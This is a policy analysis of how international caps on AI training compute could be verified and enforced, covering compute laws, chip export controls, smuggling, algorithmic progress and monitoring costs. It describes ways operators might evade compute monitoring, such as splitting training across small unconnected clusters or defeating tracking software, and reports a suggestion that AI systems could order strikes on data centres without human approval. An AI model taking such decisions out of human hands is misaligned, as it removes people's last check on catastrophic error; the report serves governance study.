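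Even excellent tools might not lead to an agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a War on the Rocks article on arms control, traces the dispute over nuclear test inspections partly to secrecy. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, though they also disagreed on other points. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have given each side more confidence, but they would also have given foreign officials more chances to spy.

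Daley expects the same conflict over AI, and expects it to worsen as monitoring improves. While checking one training run, inspectors might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, which sites do military work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Even a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if a rival stored them for a more powerful AI to analyse later. A government that fears this will release less data. Opponents of the agreement can then use the remaining uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

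Verification researchers had already designed their systems to protect secrets, though not in response to Daley. In the working draft's system, inspectors hold hashes that are meaningless by themselves, and only a verdict leaves the sealed computers. Nuclear inspectors have developed similar devices, which measure a warhead and display only a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues would also limit monitoring to operations that use thousands of chips for months, which would spare most users. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that investing in verification now can reduce its cost and the security concerns, making agreements more likely.

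These designs weaken the comparison with 1963, when each extra inspection meant another visit by foreigners. Extra re-runs inside a sealed system reveal very little. If 1 percent of the work were undeclared, raising the chance of detection from 95 to 99 percent would take 160 more checks but no extra visits. Governments would still have to agree on how much undeclared work they could tolerate, which Daley rightly calls a political decision.

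The designs protect secrets least well when a check fails. The cause might be cheating, a software bug or a stray memory error, and inspectors would need to see more to find out which. The working draft suggests that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly revealing investigations, but leaves the details open. An operator with real secrets would resist those investigations even if it had not cheated, and its refusal would look like evidence of cheating.

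Daley thinks governments should keep trying. He wants monitoring systems that let the inspected side verify exactly what information inspectors collected and kept. He also wants joint tests of what each system can detect and what information it leaks, before negotiators commit to fixed demands. Scientists from many countries spent two decades doing this for nuclear test monitoring, and negotiators later built their work into the comprehensive test ban treaty.

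## What existing chip and computing rules have achieved

No government limits training in order to prevent AGI, but several already have rules for counting, reporting or restricting computing power for other reasons. Their experience is the best available evidence of how a limit might work in practice. Safety laws in the United States and Europe require developers of the largest models to disclose some of what they do, and American export controls are meant to stop Chinese organizations from getting advanced chips.

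### Laws that count training computation

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP for a model; 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests; report each cluster's location and size | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | In force for new models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
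| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents to the state | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Much the same as California's, with faster incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Of these, only the executive order covered computers as well as models. Its threshold for clusters was the same speed as Aguirre's later cap, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s computing with 16-bit numbers, though the order did not specify a number format. Each of the five largest data centres of late 2026 has more than seven times that capacity. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a specialised model can be dangerous without being large. The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun to compel reports. The Commerce Department then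 proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Trump took office and revoked the order. The scheme lasted less than fifteen months because a president can revoke a predecessor's order without Congress's approval.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for its developer, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies book computing power well ahead, the Commission can sometimes learn of a training run before it ends. The Commission may also have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market, but it has no power to stop a company from training the model or using it elsewhere.

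California and New York impose their main duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and other later training towards its compute threshold, and requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident under California's law and will have 72 hours under New York's. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated a training run at the compute threshold would cost.

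Congress has passed nothing similar. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill called the FRONTIER Act, whose revised draft would override only weaker state laws. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These requirements address the fears of a ban's supporters more directly than any FLOP threshold does, but the bill would only require information.

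These laws show that a legislature can write a training-compute threshold into law and that developers can calculate whether they have passed it. Regulators largely rely on developers to report their own compute use. Under-reporting today spares a developer some paperwork, but under a ban it would let the developer build a prohibited model, so honest reporting now is weak evidence that developers would report honestly then.

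### American limits on chip exports

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules measure a chip's total processing performance the same way the MIRI draft does, by multiplying the chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. An H100 scores about 15,800 units. Exporters and officials already have practice with a unit that a treaty might use.

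The Biden administration came closest to an international cap on chips with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three groups, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Eighteen allies could buy unlimited American chips, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country had a default quota of 790 million units, or about 50,000 H100s, and could get up to twice that by making security commitments to Washington. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025).

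The quotas never had any effect, so nobody knows whether national quotas on chips would work. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce them, and drafted a replacement. The Commerce Department sent a rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The quotas were not formally repealed until November 2026.

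Meanwhile the administration loosened its limits on direct sales to China. It had normally refused licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as an H100 but has more memory. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on processing performance and stay under a limit on memory speed. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and may send China at most half as many of the chips as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample before each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

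These conditions protect American supply and the American lead, but they do not limit what a Chinese buyer may train. According to Lau and colleagues, officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May, though none had shipped by then. Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 sales to China. If most of the approved chips were H200s, the sales would have exceeded Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which suggests that a change of policy can undo more of a restriction than years of smuggling.

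### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in Thailand or Malaysia over the internet. The Commerce Department used to advise that its export rules did not cover these rentals. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reversed that position.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the site gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries more than 12 million units of processing performance. The restricted countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Vanguard (2026) gives the threshold as about 750 H100s, which could reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. No licence is needed for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

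The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre starts renting installed chips to a Chinese company above the threshold, its operator needs a licence too. Operators that already had such customers must obtain one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Exporters must keep records of how each data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the government presumes that the exporter knew about any violation.

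Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country who trains a model for a Chinese company, and that sites linked into a single pool count as one. Chips at unconnected sites do not appear to be counted together, so a developer might lawfully rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. It could not easily use them all for one ordinary training run, but distributed training might make the arrangement worthwhile.

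The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the supplier reports the recipient, model and number of chips each month. These reports are the beginnings of a chip register for those countries. Malaysia will also require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use.

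The stated purpose of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to prevent foreign governments from using American computing power for weapons, espionage and disinformation. The rule uses "super intelligence" throughout because a recent executive order adopted that phrase as the government's name for AI in general. It does not address the prevention of superintelligence in the usual sense.

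The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may also face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it once thought it needed new legislation. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House of Representatives but is not law. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times that the department considered a similar control in the mid-2000s, until its lawyers concluded that it lacked the power.

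### Bills before Congress

Congress may soon settle part of that question. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, lawmakers had cleared three bills by 3 December 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. None of the three had become law by then.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised text that would make it permanent. The bill also has provisions against remote access, which could supply some of the authority that the November rule may lack. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the bill, as first introduced, would have given Congress 30 days to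 block individual export licences.

The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to stop selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and would extend American controls to their companies if negotiations failed. It would also require ASML and its competitors to get American permission to service restricted machines already in China. An earlier draft would have banned this servicing, but negotiators softened it.

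The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show that nobody has diverted them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, reads the March 2026 version as letting the Commerce Department choose among location checks, "periodic" audits at the buyer's site and other methods, and take up to a year to impose a first requirement. Rehman objects that predictable audits give owners time to move the chips. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

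Industry opposition to tracking has weakened. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But on 30 November Nvidia, the largest chip designer, announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software to track their processors' locations, so that the US government can audit them. Nvidia has thereby conceded that tracking is practical enough to require, although software on a customer's machine is easier to defeat than a check built into the chip.

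### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed case

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which is a small part of the world's stock but about a third of China's. It reports that indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of them.

Two other kinds of evidence point to a large trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Traders could have created this gap by hiding the true destination from Malaysian customs, though the two countries might also record shipments differently. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 advertisements for restricted chips. The sellers' figures implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS calls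 these data patchy and probably unreliable.

A civil fine can reach about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is more, and a criminal conviction can bring 20 years in prison, according to Mondaq. Smuggling still happens on a large scale, probably because few people expect to be caught.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether the company had diverted restricted chips to China. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department took over the criminal case in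 late 2025, but the Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Singapore has looked into possible false customs declarations, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips left the country. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Investigators had unusual advantages in this case. They knew the company's name, its supplier kept complete sales records and a friendly government let them into the buildings, but the blacklisting still took about two years. Politics may have added to the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had acted late, and Trump suggested it might have held back to protect relations with China. The department says it followed proper procedure.

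### How much Chinese developers rent

Renting foreign chips was generally legal until November 2026, so it required no smuggling. Business Standard reports that the Institute for Progress estimates rented foreign chips could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Both forecasts seem to predate the new rule.

Some of the best Chinese models apparently depended on American chips. The White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand containing Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that the United States bars from sale to China. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group had also used Blackwell chips for their latest models. DePue's analysis was published on social media and does not distinguish smuggled chips from rented ones. But together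 with the White House statement, it is hard to reconcile with the argument that export controls kept the strongest hardware away from Chinese developers.

The rental gap stems more from how Washington wrote the rules than from how it enforced them. The controls regulated where chips went when they needed to regulate who could use them. A training cap on computers within a country's borders would have the same weakness unless it also counted training by that country's companies abroad. The first deadline under the November rule is still two months away, so there is no evidence yet of whether the rule will close the gap.

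Export controls can also strengthen the competitor they target. The Townhall article, by a former congressman, compares the new bills with a 1998 law that treated American satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. Similarly, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, and DeepSeek plans to train its next main model mostly on Huawei chips.

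However, counting chips exaggerates Huawei's progress. Huawei's best chips are five to eight times less powerful than Nvidia's, according to Feith's analysis for the Hudson Institute. Feith also cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The controls have left China short of computing power, but they have also given it a strong reason to build a supply chain that American rules can't control. An agreement to cap AI would need China's government to control that supply chain.

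### How far the record applies to an agreed cap

The smuggling figures probably overstate how much private companies would evade a cap that China had agreed to. China's government has no duty to enforce another country's export controls, and because those controls are meant to hold China back, it has a strong reason to ignore Chinese companies that get around them. Under an agreed cap, Chinese customs officers and police would be expected to stop the trade in untracked chips, and a company that bought them would be breaking Chinese law.

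Export rules provide much less evidence about cheating by governments than about cheating by commercial buyers. Most known cases involve commercial buyers, who left customs records, advertisements and unhappy suppliers. A state that secretly built a data centre with its own domestic chips would leave few of these traces, and no export rule has tested whether outsiders would find it.

Existing rules also do not show that a major power will restrain its own developers. The November rule reduces American companies' foreign business somewhat, and the state laws make them disclose some information they could otherwise keep secret, but none of these measures limits what a company may train at home. A cap would restrict the United States most, because it has most of the world's AI computing power.

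Slowness is a more direct reason for concern. The US government took four years to get from its first chip controls to a rule on renting chips, even though renting was an available workaround from the start. Treaty inspectors could not wait that long, because a large cluster can complete a forbidden run within hours. The suggestion that officials spared Megaspeed to protect relations with China raises the same concern. Officials would have an even stronger motive to delay under a treaty, because accusing the other side could endanger the whole agreement.

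American policy has also been inconsistent. Within two years the government created national quotas, dropped them, opened the way for H200 sales to China and then moved towards a law banning sales of better chips. Another country would want more than a regulation before giving up computing power in return for American restraint. A ratified treaty would be harder to reverse than any of these rules, but also much harder to pass.

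### Where diplomacy stands

Talks between the United States and China have produced little that bears on AI training, and no limit on it. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI's risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump left for Asia on 16 November 2026, the day the remote-access rule came out, expecting to meet Xi for the third time that year. The two countries had a fragile trade truce at the time.

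The United States might offer to relax its export controls in return for inspections of Chinese data centres, which would give China a reason to accept a cap on computing. But if Congress writes the controls into law this month, a president will have less freedom to trade them away. Chinese leaders might also see any proposed cap as another attempt to keep their country behind.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on 30 November 2026, to be negotiated while Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact would at least bring the right governments together. It contains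 no cap on computation, though it does include disclosure and independent checks, which governments would need to enforce a cap.

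## How long a limit would keep working

Better algorithms weaken any limit fixed in FLOP. Suppose that the computation needed for a given ability falls *r*-fold a year, and that the limit starts out *m* times below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. A lawful run could then produce a dangerous model after

*t* = ln *m* ÷ ln *r*

years. Barnett cites estimates of *r* from 3 to 60. For a limit set 100 times below the danger level, wherever that is, the formula gives these times:

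| Yearly fall in the computation needed | How long the limit lasts | Time added by making it ten times stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 1 year |
| 16-fold | 20 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 13 months | 7 months |

### Where the estimates come from

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They counted only pre-training, so the figure leaves out the post-training methods behind today's reasoning models. They also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any one time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho admits that this assumption was false and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

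The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, which MIRI's Aaron Scher published in December 2025. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten tests. For each score, Scher found the smallest amount of computation any model had needed to reach it, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. A few odd models can distort such figures. For one score, the computation needed appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year, partly because Grok 3 reached it with an enormous amount of computation and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less.

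Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Ho now guesses 10-fold, with an interval from 2 to 50, but warns that this guess might change from day to day.

Scher measured how quickly developers match an ability that someone else has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading, because the follower knows that the goal is possible and can train a small model on a larger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's ability with 3 percent of the computation. But this technique does little to make the small model more capable than the larger one. If a ban had stopped everyone from building a dangerous model, developers would have none to copy, and permitted training runs would probably approach the danger level more slowly than the sixtyfold figure implies. Developers could still quickly match the best existing models,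 which matters if some of those are nearly dangerous.

Supporters would lower the limit as methods improve, but they could not do so for long. To give the same protection after five years of threefold progress a year, the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 4 × 10^21, which a single H100 could perform in four months. At tenfold a year, it would have to fall to 10^19 FLOP, or seven hours on one H100. At sixtyfold, it would have to fall to three seconds on one H100. A dangerous model is unlikely to be trainable in three seconds, so the fastest rates probably can't last five years. But even at the slowest rate, inspectors would have to try to police individual chips.

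### How much a cap would slow research

All these rates describe a period when companies were using more computing power every year, so a cap might reduce them.

The best evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Ho's team had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small language models without the main inventions of that period to see how much each had contributed. Together, the inventions they tested this way improved efficiency less than tenfold.

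Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes that help large models more than small ones. The transformer replaced an older network design, the LSTM, and researchers found a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. A transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023, the two changes made up 88 percent of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that limits on computation, including legal ones, may substantially slow the improvement of algorithms.

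One estimate is that a decade of research may have made very small training runs, of about 10^16 FLOP, only 20 times more efficient, a gain of 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, a limit set 100 times below the danger level would last 15 years. However, the MIRI limit is 100 million times larger than those runs, so developers who obeyed it would keep the full benefit of the transformer and lose only inventions that help above 10^24 FLOP. The result for 2023 is also uncertain, because the experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP and were extrapolated over a further ten-thousandfold increase.

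Barnett (2025) is less hopeful about caps. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 inventions used in Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computation behind each. Researchers who never had more than eight H100s could still have made about half of these inventions, so the MIRI draft's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have prevented at most about half. The experiments that introduced the transformer took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could now do in 28 hours. Nine of the inventions took almost no computation in total, although some of these needed many chips for a short time.

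Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each invention, not failed attempts or later tests on large models. The count also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research finding that the largest advances did need a lot of computation to develop and validate. These findings are compatible if researchers can often invent a method with little computation but can't tell how good it is until they try it at scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found some support for this. In their tests, methods that help large models made small ones worse, while methods that work at any size reduced the computation needed by up to 3.5-fold. Under a cap, researchers might therefore try some of the best ideas and abandon them.

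A cap may also slow research more in future than it would have in the past. The computation used for a typical invention has grown 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett calculates that if this continues, the median invention will use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s in 2028. AI systems that do research would not remove this constraint, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments among the things that could limit them.

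Improvements in training data are harder to restrict by limiting computers. Ho suspects better data explains much of recent progress, partly because models kept improving for a year in which training computation hardly grew. Developers can also do a lot with limited hardware. According to Sanderson and colleagues, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for a Llama model that was no more capable. A cap on computation alone would probably slow progress in methods by a useful amount, but it would not come close to stopping it.

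### Inference scaling and distributed training

Inference scaling, or letting a finished model compute for longer on each problem, also weakens a limit on training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models, which work this way, was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training computation. A gain of that size cuts a 100-fold safety margin to tenfold, which halves the time the limit would keep working at any rate of progress.

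Each answer costs more the longer a model computes, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Better algorithms account for about a threefold drop each year. Scher argues that the price hardly matters for catastrophic risks, because a malicious user can afford many attempts. In one experiment, a working cyberattack tool cost about $24. A critic replied that the hardest tasks cost far more. The price probably matters little to someone who needs to succeed once, but a great deal to someone who wants to run an entire research laboratory of AI agents.

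Distributed training threatens a different rule, the limit on how large a cluster people may keep without inspection. The MIRI agreement was drafted in the expectation that ordinary internet links would be too slow for serious training.

MIRI tested that assumption in 2026. One of its researchers reviewed published experiments and built a simulator to predict how well distributed training would work at untried scales. The results showed that limiting computing speed alone left a gap, so MIRI added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory for any unmonitored cluster, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model on unregistered chips and requires five times as many separate clusters. Some honest owners would also lose chips, because an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the most H200s anyone could keep in an unmonitored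 cluster would fall from 16 to nine.

Doubling the cost would not deter a determined government. The larger number of sites matters more, because each site adds equipment to buy and people who might talk. It is unclear how long the new limit will be enough, since AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods of distributed training.

### Which losses are permanent

Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how easily they could reverse each one:

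| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Operators learn to defeat monitoring |
| Training limits | Algorithmic progress; inference scaling and new kinds of AI | Distributed training; failure of limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one spreads by itself | | |
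| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations |

The ratings are Barnett's judgement. The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because eight of the other fourteen failures can lead directly to somebody training a dangerous model, which is almost impossible to undo. A government that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year, but by then someone may have trained a model whose deletion nobody can verify. A war between the United States and China would have a similar effect, because it would end negotiations and give both sides a stronger reason to build advanced AI.

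Barnett recommends policies that would keep the option open at a fairly low cost. Governments would trace existing chips, require location reporting on new ones, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware. They would keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that seem unlikely to accept inspections later. They would also pay for better monitoring tools and require developers to report their models' abilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips. The United States and China could also begin telling each other where their data centres are and what their models can do.

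None of these policies would slow algorithmic progress, which Barnett rates among the hardest losses to reverse. If governments adopted all of them, a later limit would be easier to enforce because they would know where the chips were. But it still wouldn't be safe to wait, since after five years far fewer chips might be enough to train a dangerous model.

### What happens when a limit ends

When a limit ends, developers could suddenly use the unused chips and untried ideas that built up under it, known as an overhang. Suppose a ban on large training runs lasts three years, while each year the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold and methods become three times as efficient. When the ban ends, developers have 16 times as many chips and methods 27 times as efficient, which together are equivalent to about 420 times as much computation. Without the ban they would have had at least as much, but they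 would have used it gradually, with some chance to notice problems along the way.

The jump would probably be smaller in practice, because companies that can't train large models have less reason to buy chips. A limit that also covered chip production and research, as the MIRI draft does, would reduce the jump further. Plan A is more vulnerable to this problem because it lets computing power grow.

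Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, compares Plan A to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with "dry tinder". In the scenario, governments pause software progress in about 2030, but computing power grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A's team estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Developers could also draw on a public list of forbidden techniques, because Plan A requires them to publish their research.

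The explosion could take longer than one day, because that figure depends on a rule of thumb holding over a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power, and because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. But even if the speed-up were ten times smaller, the explosion would take less than a week. The objection is strongest if Gundlach and colleagues are right that progress depends on large computers. In that case, a shortage of computing power might have slowed or prevented an intelligence explosion, and Plan A would remove that shortage. Davidson adds that people who think disaster is almost certain without a deal have less to lose from the extra speed.

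Plan A addresses this problem by having each side threaten to destroy the other's data centres if the deal fails. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would probably lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which might by then make up most of the economy, because the United States could otherwise rebuild quickly. Nuclear deterrence works by making both sides afraid to strike first, whereas Plan A needs one side to be willing to strike first. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could decide to strike without human approval. This would avoid the hesitation, but people would lose their last chance to catch a false alarm.

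Davidson leans towards the reverse at first, freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could switch to Plan A later by building more chips, but they would find it very hard to destroy valuable factories and data centres they already had. The main drawback, which Plan A's team points out, is that software leaks to secret projects. Davidson accepts this, proposes better security and favouring methods that work only on large computers, and remains unsure which approach is safer.

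### How much time a limit gains

The time that a limit lasts is not the same as the delay it causes, because developers would have needed some time to build a dangerous model anyway. Suppose that the largest training run today uses 10^27 FLOP, that a dangerous model would take 10^29 FLOP with today's methods, and that without a limit the largest runs would keep growing fivefold a year. The table shows how long it would take before somebody could train a dangerous model:

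| Yearly algorithmic progress | No limit | Limit of 10^27 FLOP | Limit of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 years | 4.2 years | 10.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 2 years | 5 years |
| 60-fold | 10 months | 13 months | 2.8 years |

If progress is tenfold a year, a limit at today's record size gains only about ten months, while the MIRI limit gains nearly four years. If the limit also slowed research, so that progress fell to threefold a year, a limit at today's record size would gain three years and the MIRI limit more than nine. These figures assume that everyone obeys and that the danger level is 10^29, but nobody knows the true level.

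A delay by one company gains far less time. Anthropic, for example, postponed pre-training from November 2026 until at least January. In the announcement, Dario Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the AI Futures Project estimates that the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

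This is probably partly because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which UA.News reports will make up for some of the lost time. Competitors have not stopped either, so Anthropic is giving up a large part of any lead it has, while the world gains less than a week. The six weeks may still be worthwhile if they prevent the theft of a model, and Amodei says Anthropic will extend the pause if its security is not good enough by January.

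Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new leading model for their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. A wait causes more delay than a single pause because it applies to every new model, but the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results are rough guides at best, because AI sped up Anthropic's research much sooner than the AI Futures Project had forecast.

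People also disagree about how much delay would be enough. Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. By the estimates in the table, a limit at today's record size would gain an extra year only if algorithms improved at close to the slowest rate. A delay of many years would require a much lower limit, restrictions on research, or both.

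## What enforcement would cost, and who would pay

Lower limits gain more time, but they place heavier burdens on more people. Someone has to pay for the monitoring. People also miss out on the benefits of AI that would otherwise have been built, lose some privacy and freedom, and face the risk that governments will go to war or abuse their new powers. Each of these burdens and risks grows as a rule extends beyond a few hundred giant data centres to university clusters and, eventually, home computers.

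### Running the monitoring

Equipment would be the cheapest part of enforcement. Plan A's team thinks the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Cankaya estimates that taps on the fast connections inside a data centre would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the total, far more than taps on its outside links. Neither estimate comes from a disinterested party, since Plan A's team is estimating the cost of its own plan and Cankaya works for MIRI. Both estimates cover equipment but not inspectors' salaries. Both are well below 10 percent, which is the most that companies and governments would probably accept, according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*.

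*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts this year's worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion. At Plan A's percentages, monitoring everything built in such a year would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals, according to figures cited by Scher and colleagues. Its regular budget, which also pays for work other than inspections, is a little over €400 million a year. Monitoring AI could therefore cost two to twenty times the agency's entire regular budget, but no more than about 1 percent of spending on data centres.

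Data centre owners would presumably pay for the equipment and pass the cost on to customers. Scott Alexander guesses in Astral Codex Ten that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30 percent a year. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would fund the inspectorate and agree on how to split the cost.

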